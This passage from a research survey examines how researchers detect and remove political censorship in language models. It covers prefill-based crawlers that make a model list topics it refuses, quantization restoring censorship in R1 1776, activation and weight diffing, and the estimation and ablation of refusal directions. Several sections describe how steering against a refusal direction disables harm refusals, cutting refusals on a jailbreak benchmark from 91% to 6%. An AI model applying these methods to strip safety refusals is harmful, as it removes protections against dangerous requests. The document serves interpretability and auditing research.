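Rager and colleagues report in their abstract that the crawler found 31 of the 36 topics within 1,000 prompts. But their results by category add up to 30, which matches the recall of 0.83 and the six missed topics they list in the text. The better figure is therefore 30, compared with 28 (a recall of about 0.77) for simply asking.

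On this model, the crawler found only two more topics than simply asking the model did: subjective questions and requests for kinds of output the model cannot produce. Simply asking needed fewer prompts. Both methods found all 16 topics in the first six categories, which are closest to harm refusal. The topics they missed were all in categories about other kinds of request, especially requests that treat the model as a person. The crawler keeps only items that the model refuses in practice, so it may have missed some topics because the model did not learn to refuse them despite its training data.

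This benchmark provides little evidence about censorship, because none of the 36 topics is specific to Chinese politics. Rager and colleagues warn against extending the result to DeepSeek's models, which were trained very differently. Recall also does not count false positives, so the benchmark does not show how many of the crawler's other topics were mistakes.

### Crawling models with undisclosed training

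The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, the Llama-based version of R1. It found 12 groups of topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive, and the model refused all of them. They include Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang (as one group), human rights, protests, the Chinese political system and censorship itself. Rager and colleagues report that repeatedly asking the model to list its forbidden topics revealed subjects such as privacy violations, but not the China-sensitive ones. A researcher who relied on these answers would have concluded that the model had ordinary safety training and no political censorship.

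When tested with the same crawl, Llama-3.3-70B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 refused requests about hacking, human trafficking and weapons, as DeepSeek's model did, but answered questions on Taiwan, protests and the Chinese political system. Since DeepSeek started from Llama-3.3-70B, Llama's answers suggest that the political refusals came from DeepSeek's additional training.

The crawl of DeepSeek's model found topics that someone writing contrast prompts about Chinese politics by hand could easily overlook. Alongside Xi Jinping and "sensitive historical events", the raw output lists Covid-19 vaccination, Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and the content of internal meetings. A researcher would have to clean such a list by hand before building prompts from it. One "topic" is the model's stock apology for not having learned to answer a question, and another is "any possible problems".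 In the Llama crawl, the translation step turned the Chinese word for a Trojan, a kind of malicious software, into "horse".

There is no published training data to compare the DeepSeek results with, so nobody knows what share of the model's refused topics the crawler found. The results also depend on where in the conversation the prefilled words go. Rager and colleagues tried five positions on a related 70-billion-parameter model, and the best one revealed 16 of 17 topic groups, while others missed several.

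### The censorship that came back

That related model was R1 1776, which the American AI search company Perplexity released in February 2025 as a version of R1 without Chinese government censorship. According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, human experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party is known to censor. Perplexity trained a classifier on those topics and used it to select 40,000 relevant prompts, in several languages, from those its users had agreed to share. Perplexity's model card for the 70-billion-parameter version, *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, describes a test on more than 1,000 sensitive examples in which human annotators and language models judged whether the replies were evasive.

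Rager and colleagues crawled two copies of this smaller version. One stored its weights as 16-bit numbers, the format Perplexity released. The other was quantized to 8 bits, which means each weight was rounded to one of 256 values so that the model takes up less memory and is cheaper to run. Users normally expect quantization to reduce quality slightly and change nothing else.

The 8-bit copy refused 10 of the 12 China-sensitive topic groups, all except protests and subversive content. The 16-bit copy refused none of those 10. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit copy skipped its reasoning and apologized, while the 16-bit copy reasoned about the question and described the protests. The copies differed in this way in both English and Chinese. Perplexity's public service had the same problem. One of the company's engineers confirmed that the service was running the quantized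 model, although the company had evaluated the unquantized one during development. Perplexity had fixed the service by April 8, 2025.

The case supports Rager and colleagues' recommendation to audit the exact copy of a model that people will use. They also present it as evidence that crawling finds refusals that a fixed test misses, but it supports that claim less strongly. Tiananmen is an obvious subject for any test of Chinese censorship, so Perplexity's own test would probably have caught the problem if the company had run it on the quantized copy.

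It is unclear why rounding would restore censorship. The forum post *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing* suggests that Perplexity's training may have taught the model to answer through a mechanism so fragile that rounding errors broke it. A reply proposes that rounding could undo the training if the training changed the weights by less than the gap between the values that 8-bit numbers can represent. Suppose the gap is 0.01 and training moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.503. Both numbers round to 0.50, so the change disappears. A change from 0.504 to 0.507 would survive, because those numbers round to 0.50 and 0.51. Neither the post nor its replies include a test of these ideas.

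The rounding explanation also requires the weights to have been censored before Perplexity trained them. That would fit Rager and colleagues' description of the model as a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1-70B. But Perplexity describes it as a Llama model distilled from the larger R1 1776, meaning it learned by imitating that model's output. If training began from ordinary Llama, which answered most of these questions in the crawl, there would have been no earlier censorship for rounding to restore.

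Perplexity's training stopped the refusals in one copy of the model without erasing their cause, and changing only the number format brought them back. Whatever the mechanism, the same could happen to other behaviors removed by changing a model's weights, including by abliteration. Testing an edited model at 16 bits therefore does not show that the edit survives in the smaller copies that many people run.

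### What a crawl cannot find

The crawler detects refusals, not slant, so it might report few or no political topics for models like Qwen3.5, which gave Frank state-aligned answers instead of refusing. This problem is probably common. Noels et al. (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, compared 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia and found that each typically showed either hard or soft censorship, rarely both.

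The method also needs a model that accepts prefilled text. Anyone can prefill an open-weight model, but among the main commercial services in 2025, Anthropic's allowed prefilling while OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's did not. The method may therefore not work on hosted models, including those that Liu and colleagues found most reluctant to help with political activity in China.

The crawler can also miss subjects that a model consistently refuses but cannot name, since Rager and colleagues point out that it finds only behaviors the model can put into words. If training taught a model to avoid a set of specific events but never gave it a general idea that they were forbidden, no prefilled opening would make it list them. The misses on Tulu-3-8B may be examples of this, since people rarely think of "sharing a challenge" as a forbidden topic.

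A crawl cannot show whether a developer intended a refusal. A model may refuse a subject because its developer included it in training, or because it generalized too far from related examples. Only the training data could settle this, and developers keep those data secret for the models where the question matters most.

### Reading topics from activations and weights

Some later methods compare the internal representations of two models instead of asking a model about its rules. They look for concepts that appear in only one of the two. In principle, this can reveal slant as well as refusals.

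*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A crosscoder is a small network trained to rebuild the activations of both models from a shared dictionary of features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in each model, and only a few features are active for any one token. Ordinary crosscoders mostly learn features that help rebuild both models, so they tend to miss features found in only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary, 5% in their main runs, for features that could rebuild only one model's activations. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of matching tokens from web pages and chat conversations. A language model then wrote a short explanation of each feature, and the researchers selected the ones that looked worrying.

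Qwen's reserved features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Unedited, Qwen3-8B refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature's direction made the model produce propaganda, and subtracting it led to a more truthful answer. Narrower features covered Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and the accusation that China uses loans as a "debt trap". Steering Llama along the party-alignment feature had almost no effect. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and adding its direction made the model insist on American superiority, so the method finds national slant outside Chinese models too.

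Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected to find the political features, partly because of Rager and colleagues' crawl. They had not expected to find a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which appeared in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B when they compared it with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. Strengthening this feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. When they weakened it, the model tried to reproduce protected text but mostly made it up, and its writing became much less coherent. The DeepSeek model also had a Communist Party feature. This replicates the result in a second model, but the two models are not independent because both are built on Qwen3-8B.

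The method has a high rate of false alarms. Most of the features it attributed to only one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using it to generate leads that researchers then check by steering. The results also vary between training runs. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, which used different settings or random starting points, but the narrower pro-China features appeared in only two or three. Like the crawler, the method cannot establish whether a developer intended a behavior, because a feature found in Qwen but not in Llama could come from deliberate training or from the text Qwen happened to learn from. In early trials, the method also worked poorly for comparing a pretrained-only model with its own chat version, which would be the most direct way to isolate what post-training added.

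Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, make exactly that comparison, using the weights themselves. For selected weight matrices, they subtract the pretrained-only version from the post-trained one and break the difference into simple parts:

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of the change responds to one input direction v and writes along one output direction u, and σ measures the part's size. In each layer, the method keeps the 20 largest parts from each of two matrices that write to the residual stream. The vectors u are therefore directions in the residual stream, like those used in directional ablation, but they come from the weights, so finding them doesn't require a contrast set.

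To find out what a direction does, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chat transcripts through the model and collected those whose activations aligned most strongly with the direction, positively or negatively. They first tested this on models whose training was known. For a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books, many of the collected transcripts were about Harry Potter, although the method had no information about the subject. They also used the directions to flag replies on topics that three models had been trained to forget, and caught 95% of them in a model trained to forget harmful content, 91% in the Harry Potter model, but only 36% in a model trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking.

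They then applied the method to the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had GPT-5.1 summarize the extreme transcripts for each direction in ten words or fewer. The summaries mentioned refusals for 61 directions in Qwen, 67 in Llama and 16 in OLMo. They mentioned politics for six of Qwen's roughly 1,100 directions and for none in the other models. The example they give for Qwen describes Chinese political essays, not refusals. This is evidence that political material shaped Qwen's post-training, but it does not identify which topics the model learned to avoid.

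Zhong and Raghunathan could check the summaries against OLMo's public training data. Chinese ideological content made up only about 0.1% of the examples they sampled, which is consistent with the absence of such directions. But political content of all kinds made up 1.7% to 3.7%, and it produced no directions either. They suggest that including data on a subject may not be enough to change a model's behavior. An auditor who finds no political direction in a model therefore cannot rule out political material in its training. The method also depends on the million transcripts. If none of them mentions a subject the model was trained to avoid, no summary can mention it. A handmade contrast set has the same weakness.

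## Estimating a censorship direction and checking it

After writing prompts on the topics a model avoids, a researcher still has to sort them into a contrast set. Frank sorted by subject, writing 24 prompts on six sensitive subjects, including Tiananmen and Tibet, and pairing each with a similar factual question on an unrelated subject. The alternative is to sort by behavior, running every prompt through the model and separating the ones it refuses from the ones it answers.

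Sorting prompts by subject is simpler, but a model's activations can distinguish political questions even if the model doesn't censor them. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, refused none of Frank's political prompts in English and 6.2% in Chinese, yet a simple classifier could pick out the political prompts from its activations. A difference in means would therefore produce a political direction for Yi too, even though Yi rarely refuses political prompts.

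### Scoring refusals

To sort prompts by behavior, researchers first have to measure refusal. Cyberey and Evans used text patterns. For each prompt, they sampled five openings of 15 tokens from the model and scored each one. An opening with a phrase such as "I cannot" scored 1, and a milder disclaimer such as "I'm not qualified to" scored 0.5. An opening such as "Sure" scored −1, and one that mixed refusal and compliance phrases scored 0. Any other opening scored −0.5, on the assumption that the model was probably complying. They multiplied each score f(s) by the probability that the model would write opening s after prompt x, and added up the results:

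refusal(x) = Σ p(s | x) f(s)

The assumption about unmatched openings fails for state-aligned answers. When the 32B DeepSeek model was asked about an invasion of Taiwan, its reply began with the government's commitment to the One-China principle. Those words match none of the patterns, so the rule would score the reply as probable compliance. Censored replies would then be on both sides of the contrast set, and whatever the two sides have in common cancels out of the difference in means. The evasive Chinese-language answers that Liu and colleagues found would cause the same problem.

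Multiplying by probability adds a smaller distortion. An opening's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. If each of 15 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the opening has a probability of about 0.035. A prompt that the model refuses in many different wordings therefore scores closer to 0 than one it always refuses with the same apology.

In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero and colleagues switched to a judge model after finding that pattern matching did not work on the Qwen models they studied. They collected five answers to each prompt and had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, label each one as a refusal (z = 1) or not (z = −1). Their rubric describes twelve kinds of refusal, including outright refusals, official talking points, feigned ignorance, answers too vague to be useful and garbled text. For reasoning models, they gave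 the judge only the final answer.

They then combined the five labels into one score c(x), giving more weight to the answers the model was more likely to write:

w_k = exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j)

c(x) = Σ w_k z_k

Here s_k is the average log-probability of the tokens in answer k, so long answers do not lose weight just for being long. The score c runs from −1, when the judge labels no answer a refusal, to 1, when it labels all of them refusals. Suppose the judge labels four answers as refusals, each with s = −0.2, and a fifth as a real answer, with s = −0.5. The four refusals have a combined weight of 0.844 and the fifth answer has a weight of 0.156, so c is 0.844 − 0.156 = 0.688. With equal weights it would be 0.6. García-Ferrero and colleagues treated prompts that scored between −0.15 and 0.15 as neutral.

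They report generating the five answers with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. This is puzzling, because it should produce the same answer five times, and the score would then measure only how consistently the judge labels a single answer. Five identical answers could also never give a neutral score, because five equally weighted votes can't get closer to a tie than 0.2. Since they did find neutral prompts, their answers presumably varied.

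The judge solves the problem of state-aligned answers, but the refusal rate in *Refusal Steering* then includes propaganda and nonsense, so it should be higher than a rate based on stock phrases for the same replies. The same judge also tested the finished edit, so any systematic error in its labels affects both the direction and its test. Such errors are plausible, since Frank's human reader rejected most of another AI judge's labels of political evasion.

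### From scores to a direction

The simplest estimator is the difference in means. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* uses it for steering, citing earlier evidence that it works better for that purpose, but uses logistic regression to train classifiers on the same data. The direction that best separates two groups of activations is evidently not always the one that best changes the model's behavior.

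Cyberey and Evans used a weighted version that makes two changes. Prompts with stronger refusal scores count for more, and the researchers measure every activation from a neutral reference point h₀, the average activation on prompts whose scores were close to 0:

r_refuse = Σ refusal(x) (h_x − h₀) / Σ refusal(x)

They calculate a matching vector for the prompts the model answers, scale both vectors to length 1 and subtract one from the other. Suppose h₀ is (1, 1), and the model refuses two prompts with activations (5, 1) and (3, 3) and scores of 1 and 0.5. Measured from h₀, the activations are (4, 0) and (2, 2). Their plain average is (3, 1), but weighting them by score gives (3.33, 0.67), which is closer to the activation for the prompt the model refused more firmly.

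The reference point matters because Cyberey and Evans scale the two vectors separately. In a plain difference in means, it would cancel out, since the same vector is subtracted from both averages. With separate scaling, both groups contribute equally to the result even if the refused prompts lie far from neutral and the answered ones lie close to it.

García-Ferrero and colleagues proposed a ridge version, which also takes into account how much ordinary prompts differ from one another:

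ṽ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

Here Δ is the difference in means, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on answered prompts (how much each coordinate varies and how coordinates vary together), I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number. Scaling ṽ to length 1 gives the direction.

In a two-dimensional example of what the formula changes, suppose the averages differ by Δ = (3, 3). Among answered prompts, the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 9 and 1. The plain difference in means weights both coordinates equally and gives the direction (0.71, 0.71). With λ = 0.01, the ridge version divides the first coordinate by 9.01 and the second by 1.01, which gives (0.33, 2.97), or (0.11, 0.99) after scaling to length 1. The first coordinate could be something like prompt length, which varies a lot among ordinary questions. A gap of 3 is one standard deviation in the first coordinate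 but three in the second, so the second is a much better sign of refusal.

The ridge formula can also magnify chance differences in the sample. An activation usually has thousands of coordinates, and García-Ferrero and colleagues had only 562 answered prompts in the smaller of their two datasets. With so few prompts, the activations don't vary at all in most directions, so the formula divides by λ alone in those directions. Dividing by a λ of 0.01 turns a chance difference of 0.03 into 3, as large as the real signal in the example.

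They compared the estimators on Qwen3-Next-80B, a reasoning model with 80 billion parameters. The judge classified 92.4% of the unedited model's responses to 340 test prompts about Chinese politics as refusals. They estimated each direction from two datasets. One contrasted 579 politically sensitive prompts about China with 562 ordinary questions about China. The other had 5,209 prompts, and its ordinary prompts also covered mathematics, programming and general conversation.

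| Estimator | Refused after steering, China-only data | Refused after steering, broader data |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 33.2% | 58.8% |
| Ridge | 27.1% | 67.1% |
| Weighted | 55.0% | 33.7% |
| Weighted ridge | 47.4% | 23.8% |

The ridge adjustment lowered refusals in three of the four comparisons, so it seems to help. Changing the dataset mattered more. The unweighted estimators did better on the smaller, China-only dataset, and the weighted ones did better on the broader dataset. One likely reason is that both groups in the China-only dataset concern China, so the subject mostly cancels out. In the broader dataset, the sensitive group is all political and much of the other group is not, so a plain difference in means partly measures the difference between politics and other subjects.

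The weights are a more likely explanation for the weighted methods' success on the broader data than the neutral reference point, which García-Ferrero and colleagues credit. In their formula for the weighted ridge version, the reference point is subtracted from both group averages, so it cancels out of Δ and could only have an effect through the covariance.

The table's comparison of the estimators is less precise than it looks, because an automatic search chose the steering strength and number of layers for each run, and these settings often differed. The 340 test prompts also come from the same partly synthetic collection as many of the training prompts, so they don't test whether a direction works on unfamiliar subjects. García-Ferrero and colleagues count a rate of 23.8% as complete removal because some of the prompts ask for help with insurrection or other seriously illegal acts, and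 they regard 30% to 40% as a reasonable target. The same edit reduced the model's score on engineering questions from 76.9% to 67.7%, the largest drop among its six general-ability scores.

Adding the weighted ridge direction to the model's activations raised refusals of questions about politics around the world, including one about Britain's National Health Service, from 25% to nearly 50%, with little effect on general prompts. Adding it more strongly raised them to 72%, with a modest rise in refusals of general prompts. An attempt to reach 100% made the model refuse most general prompts as well. The direction is therefore not specific to China, although the sensitive prompts used to estimate it were about Chinese politics.

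García-Ferrero and colleagues report that the ten largest entries of their direction account for only 1.9% of its total magnitude. They argue that this complicates the idea that refusal depends on a single direction, but a single direction can have many nonzero entries. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is one direction spread evenly over four coordinates. To show that refusal needs several directions, they would have to find refusals that persist after their direction is removed.

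Frank also uses ridge regression, but only to clean a political direction he has already estimated by difference in means. He records activations on eight prompts for each of five abilities he wants to protect: mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing and safety. He calculates the average activation and the main axis of variation for each ability, then subtracts whatever part of the political direction those vectors can reproduce. This reduced the overlap from about 7% to about 0%. In a DeepSeek model, the cleaned and uncleaned directions gave identical refusal rates at every layer. Because safety is one of the protected abilities, cleaning makes the political direction nearly perpendicular to the safety vectors, so a low cosine similarity calculated afterward would not show that the model represents politics and safety separately.

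### A direction for skipping the reasoning

Thought suppression is easier to score than refusal, because it shows in a single token. When a DeepSeek model starts its reasoning section, it first writes a single line break if it is going to reason and a double line break if it is going to close the section immediately. Cyberey and Evans subtract one probability from the other:

suppression(x) = p(double line break) − p(single line break)

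A prompt with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 scores 0.85. The researchers did not need text patterns, a judge or sampled answers, because the model calculates both probabilities anyway. They estimated the thought-suppression direction with the same weighted method, using these scores instead of the refusal scores.

In the 7B model, activations for sensitive prompts had the largest components along the direction, followed by those for harmful and then harmless prompts. This order matches how often the model skips its reasoning on each kind of prompt. These components also correlated more closely with suppression scores than components along the refusal direction did with refusal scores. The refusal correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across the eight chat models tested. Cyberey and Evans suggest that refusal scores are less accurate because they depend on sampling and text patterns. The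 correlation for thought suppression may therefore be closer because suppression is easier to measure, rather than because the model represents it more cleanly.

Steering against the direction raised the probability of the single line break, and steering along it raised the probability of the double one. This shows that the direction controls whether the model starts to reason, but a separate test is needed to check whether the answer that follows is accurate. The method relies on a pattern in the output of DeepSeek's models, so researchers would need to find a comparable signal to use it on other reasoning models.

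### Removing a direction or pushing past it

Studies of political censorship often describe their edits as removing a direction or a behavior, but most of the edits do more than directional ablation, or something else entirely. The edit that Cyberey and Evans use has two parts. It moves an activation's component along the direction v back to the value at the neutral reference point, and then adds a multiple of the direction:

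h' = h − ((h − h₀)·v)v + λkv

The constant k is the component for a prompt that the model fully refuses, and the researchers vary λ between −1 and 1. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the ridge formula.) At λ = 0, only the first part of the edit remains, which returns the component to neutral. The average probability of refusing harmful prompts was then around 0.5 across the models they tested. They needed the extra push at λ = −1 to bring refusal below 10% in most models. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, it fell from 91% to 6% on JailbreakBench.

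This result seems to conflict with Arditi and colleagues' finding that plain ablation largely eliminates harm refusal. The two edits may have different effects because they set the component to different values. Suppose the average component is 6 for harmful prompts, 0 for harmless ones and 3 for neutral ones. Ablation moves a harmful prompt from 6 to 0, the harmless average, so the model complies. Cyberey and Evans's edit at λ = 0 moves it to 3, halfway between the harmful and harmless averages. Either edit could be described as removing the refusal signal. This is only a possible explanation, since the two studies also estimated their directions differently.

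García-Ferrero and colleagues tried one edit that removes the component along the direction before adding a multiple of the direction, and another that only adds the multiple. Their automatic search chose the second in every case, so all the reductions in the table above come from activation steering without removal. They are evidence that steering against the direction stops refusals, but they do not show what the model would do if the direction were absent.

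Frank's strengthened form of ablation, with strength factor α, is:

h' = h − α(h·v)v

The new component is (1 − α) times the old one, so a component of 3 becomes −21 at α = 8 and −57 at α = 20. Frank tested five values of α from 2 to 20 on Qwen3-8B. Most refusals persisted at 2, none remained at 8, and the model's writing became less coherent at 20.

At a strength of 8, the edit reverses the activation's component along the political direction and makes it seven times as large. The result therefore supports the claim that a large push in the opposite direction ends the refusals, but not the stronger claim that removing the political direction does. Most refusals persisted at a strength of 2, so plain ablation, which changes the activation half as much, would probably have left most of them in place too.

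The formula also pushes prompts with a negative component toward the political side. When α is 8, for example, a component of −1 becomes 7. Steering never does this, because it moves every activation the same way.

Overshooting may also explain some of Qwen3-8B's invented answers, because the replies Frank analyzed came from across the range of strengths, including those that damaged the model's writing. Frank concludes instead that the model stores facts about an event together with the rule that censors it, so removing one removes the other. Testing the model at a strength of 1 would help distinguish the two explanations.

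Editing the weights avoids having to choose a steering strength, but the edit is sometimes followed by more training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* removes a refusal direction from models and then lightly fine-tunes them to repair any damage, so their behavior reflects the extra training as well as the missing direction.

### Testing whether the direction is real

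Any two groups of prompts have a difference in means, so obtaining a direction doesn't show that the groups really differ. Researchers often check this by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. Frank's probes separated political from neutral prompts perfectly in all nine models, but they did equally well on questions about food and technology. They also reached 100% accuracy in Qwen3-8B when he randomly shuffled the labels, which he did 200 times.

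A straight line can separate three points on a sheet of paper however they are labeled with two labels, as long as the points do not lie on one line. With four points, some labelings can't be separated by a straight line. A flat boundary can separate more points under any labeling when there are more dimensions. Frank had 48 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, so a probe could learn any labeling of the prompts.

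Testing probes on unseen prompts removes this advantage. Probes with shuffled labels fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, while probes with the true labels reached 73% to 100% across eight models. In a stricter test, Frank trained each probe on five of the six subjects and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 93.8% to 100%, so a probe trained on Tibet, Hong Kong and other subjects could usually recognize a question about Tiananmen.

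These scores are somewhat inflated because Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results. In six of the eight models, the average score over the middle and later layers was within 6 percentage points of the best layer's score. But in GLM-4 the average was 78.8%, compared with 94.8% for the best layer, and in Phi-4-mini it was 83.3%, compared with 99.0%.

High held-out accuracy shows that a model recognizes political subjects, but not that it censors them. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99.0%, slightly higher than Qwen3-8B's 97.9%, although Qwen3-8B censors far more. So researchers also have to edit the direction and measure how the replies change, ideally on subjects they did not use to estimate it.

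Frank's results on that question are mixed. A direction estimated from Tiananmen prompts reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals of Tiananmen questions from about 100% to 0%. When he estimated a direction from eight subjects, refusals across his larger set fell only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. He suggests that averaging over many subjects dilutes the effect on each one. A simpler explanation also fits the results, which is that the first direction was specific to Tiananmen and no single direction controls all of the model's political refusals. The small reduction is hard to reconcile with his statement that ablating the political direction eliminates refusal entirely in every model.

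Frank acknowledges another weakness in the Tiananmen result. Four of the eight Tiananmen prompts he used to choose the strength were also used to measure the effect. To correct this, he chose the strength on two prompts and tested it on two others, plus eight from a separate set. The edited model refused neither of the two at any layer and at most one of the eight. Frank considers the problem resolved, but the unedited model refused none of these ten prompts, so the edit had no refusals to remove and the check cannot show that it works on new prompts.

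### Control directions

Frank checked that his edit did more than disturb the model by trying three control directions (sentiment, formality and random) at six layers each. The table shows the largest change in refusals from any of these 18 controls. The counts are his percentages multiplied by the number of prompts.

| Model | Prompts | Refused before editing | Largest change from a control |
|---|---|---|---|
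| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48 | 6 | 3 |
| GLM-4 | 48 | 5 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 48 | 2 | 2 |

The controls are informative only for Qwen3-8B, which refused 17 prompts before editing and changed its response to at most two under the controls. DeepSeek-R1-7B initially refused only two prompts, and a control changed that count by two. In Phi-4-mini, a sentiment control raised refusals from three to seven, which Frank describes as a change of one prompt rather than four. DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini started with so few refusals that the political direction could eliminate all of them and still not do much more than a control did.

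The random direction is also a weak control for this formula, because the size of the edit depends on the activation's component along the direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length. The component along the political direction is probably larger, so at the same strength factor the random edit would disturb the model much less. A fairer control would move the activation as far as the political edit does.

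In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the parts of a model that turn recognition of a subject into refusal. Using 120 pairs of sensitive and neutral prompts, he swapped the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, from one prompt in each pair to the other, in both directions. For a head in layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, replacing its output on the sensitive prompts closed about 1.1% of the gap in how well the model predicted a neutral reply. He then randomly flipped the signs of the paired results 10,000 times, and none of the random versions gave as large a value for the statistic that combines the two directions.

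Such an effect can be statistically convincing and still make no difference to the user, which internal measurements alone would not show. The matching head in Phi-4-mini had a larger internal effect, about 3.4% of the gap, but when Frank disabled it, the model still refused all 30 test prompts that it had refused before. Editing 26 heads at once reduced the number of refusals to 18.

### How many prompts are enough

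The number of prompts affects the angle of a direction as well as the accuracy of a probe. To check his political directions, Frank redrew his 48 prompts at random 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and estimated the direction again each time. In Qwen3-8B, the new directions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original from layer 12 onward. The similarity ranged from 0.55 to 0.80 in GLM-4 and from 0.58 to 0.83 in Phi-4-mini. He attributes the instability to those two models having no trained censorship policy. The prompts do not determine those two directions precisely, so conclusions that depend on their exact angles are uncertain.

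Comparing two directions is harder because both estimates contain errors. Frank first estimated a harm refusal direction from eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and compared it with the political direction. In Yi, the cosine similarity was 0.83, which suggested that the model handled the two subjects almost identically. When he estimated the harm refusal direction again from 120 pairs, the similarity fell to 0.06. In GLM-4, re-estimating the direction instead raised the similarity at one early layer from −0.11 to 0.93.

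Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons, more than the 24 pairs he used for his own political direction or the 32 prompts per side that Joad and colleagues used for their directions. He based the recommendation on random subsets of the larger set of harmful prompts. As the subsets grew from 8 to 90 pairs, the width of the 95% confidence interval for the cosine similarity fell from 0.50 to 0.27 in GLM-4 and from 0.10 to 0.06 in Yi.

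For Yi, the choice of subjects probably mattered at least as much as the number of prompts. If random sets of eight pairs give similarities within a range only 0.10 wide, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference between 0.06 and 0.83, which suggests that sample size was not the main problem. The original eight pairs covered only cybersecurity, violence and social engineering. The 120 pairs also included fraud, drugs and misinformation, and 60 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Adding more prompts on the same few subjects would not have corrected the error.

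## Whether political censorship and harm refusal share a direction

Whether an edit can remove political refusals but keep harm refusals depends on how the model connects the two, which it could plausibly do in three ways.

Political censorship and harm refusal could share one direction. Anything post-training taught the model to avoid would then shift its activations the same way, and the model would refuse when the shift was large enough. They could instead use separate directions, with political and harmful prompts leading to refusal independently. Or the model could recognize politics and harm along different directions, with both feeding a single direction that produces the refusal.

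Political censorship and harm refusal can start from separate directions and share an output direction, as in a toy activation with three numbers for politics, harm and refusal. A political prompt starts as (2, 0, 0), a harmful one as (0, 3, 0) and an ordinary one as (0, 0, 0). A later layer writes the sum of the first two numbers into the third, which gives (2, 0, 2) for the political prompt and (0, 3, 3) for the harmful one. Ablating the politics direction before that layer stops only the political refusals, while ablating the refusal direction after it stops both kinds.

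| Arrangement | Cosine similarity | Ablating the political direction | Ablating the harm direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | Near 1 | Stops both | Stops both |
| Separate directions | Usually near 0 | Stops political refusals | Stops harm refusals |
| Shared output, directions track recognition | Near 0 | Stops political refusals | Stops harm refusals |
| Shared output, directions track refusing | Near 1 | Stops both | Stops both |

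The last two rows describe the same model. Experiments on it give different results depending on whether their contrast sets isolate recognizing a subject or refusing to discuss it.

### The angle between the two directions

Frank compared the harm and political directions in five models. He estimated the harm direction from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and the political direction from his 24 sensitive questions and their neutral counterparts. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two directions at increasing depth.

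| Layers | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4 | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Phi-4-mini | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 0.02 | 0.93 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| 8–12 | 0.04 | 0.84 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 15–18 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 20–24 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 26–30 | 0.06 | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The squared cosine between two directions is the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other. This share never exceeds 0.4% in Qwen3-8B, but it is 86% in the early layers of GLM-4. Frank also resampled both sets of prompts 1,000 times. In Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-7B, Phi-4-mini and Yi, the 95% confidence intervals he reports for the cosine all include zero. At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.11. These four models evidently don't use one direction to detect both politics and harm.

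GLM-4 looked like an exception until Frank re-estimated its political direction from a broader set of 24 prompts, which covered eight subjects and ranged from neutral to provocative. The cosine between the political and harm refusal directions at layer 6 fell from 0.93 to 0.16, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.30. He suggests that GLM-4 may reuse its harm detection for a few narrow political topics but not for political content in general.

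The choice of comparison prompts could also explain the 0.93 cosine. The narrow set's neutral questions were about unrelated subjects, while the broader set comes from the collection that pairs Chinese events with Western ones of similar gravity. A general signal for disturbing subjects cancels out if both sides of a contrast set concern state violence, but if only the political side does, the signal stays in the political direction and would make it overlap with the harm direction. Sampling error is a less likely cause, since random errors in two estimates usually push their cosine toward zero.

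Frank also tested whether a political direction transfers between models. Qwen3-8B's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.004 with GLM-4's, and ablating Qwen3-8B's direction in GLM-4 reduced refusals from five to four of 48 prompts. He concludes that each developer's training produces its own political direction.

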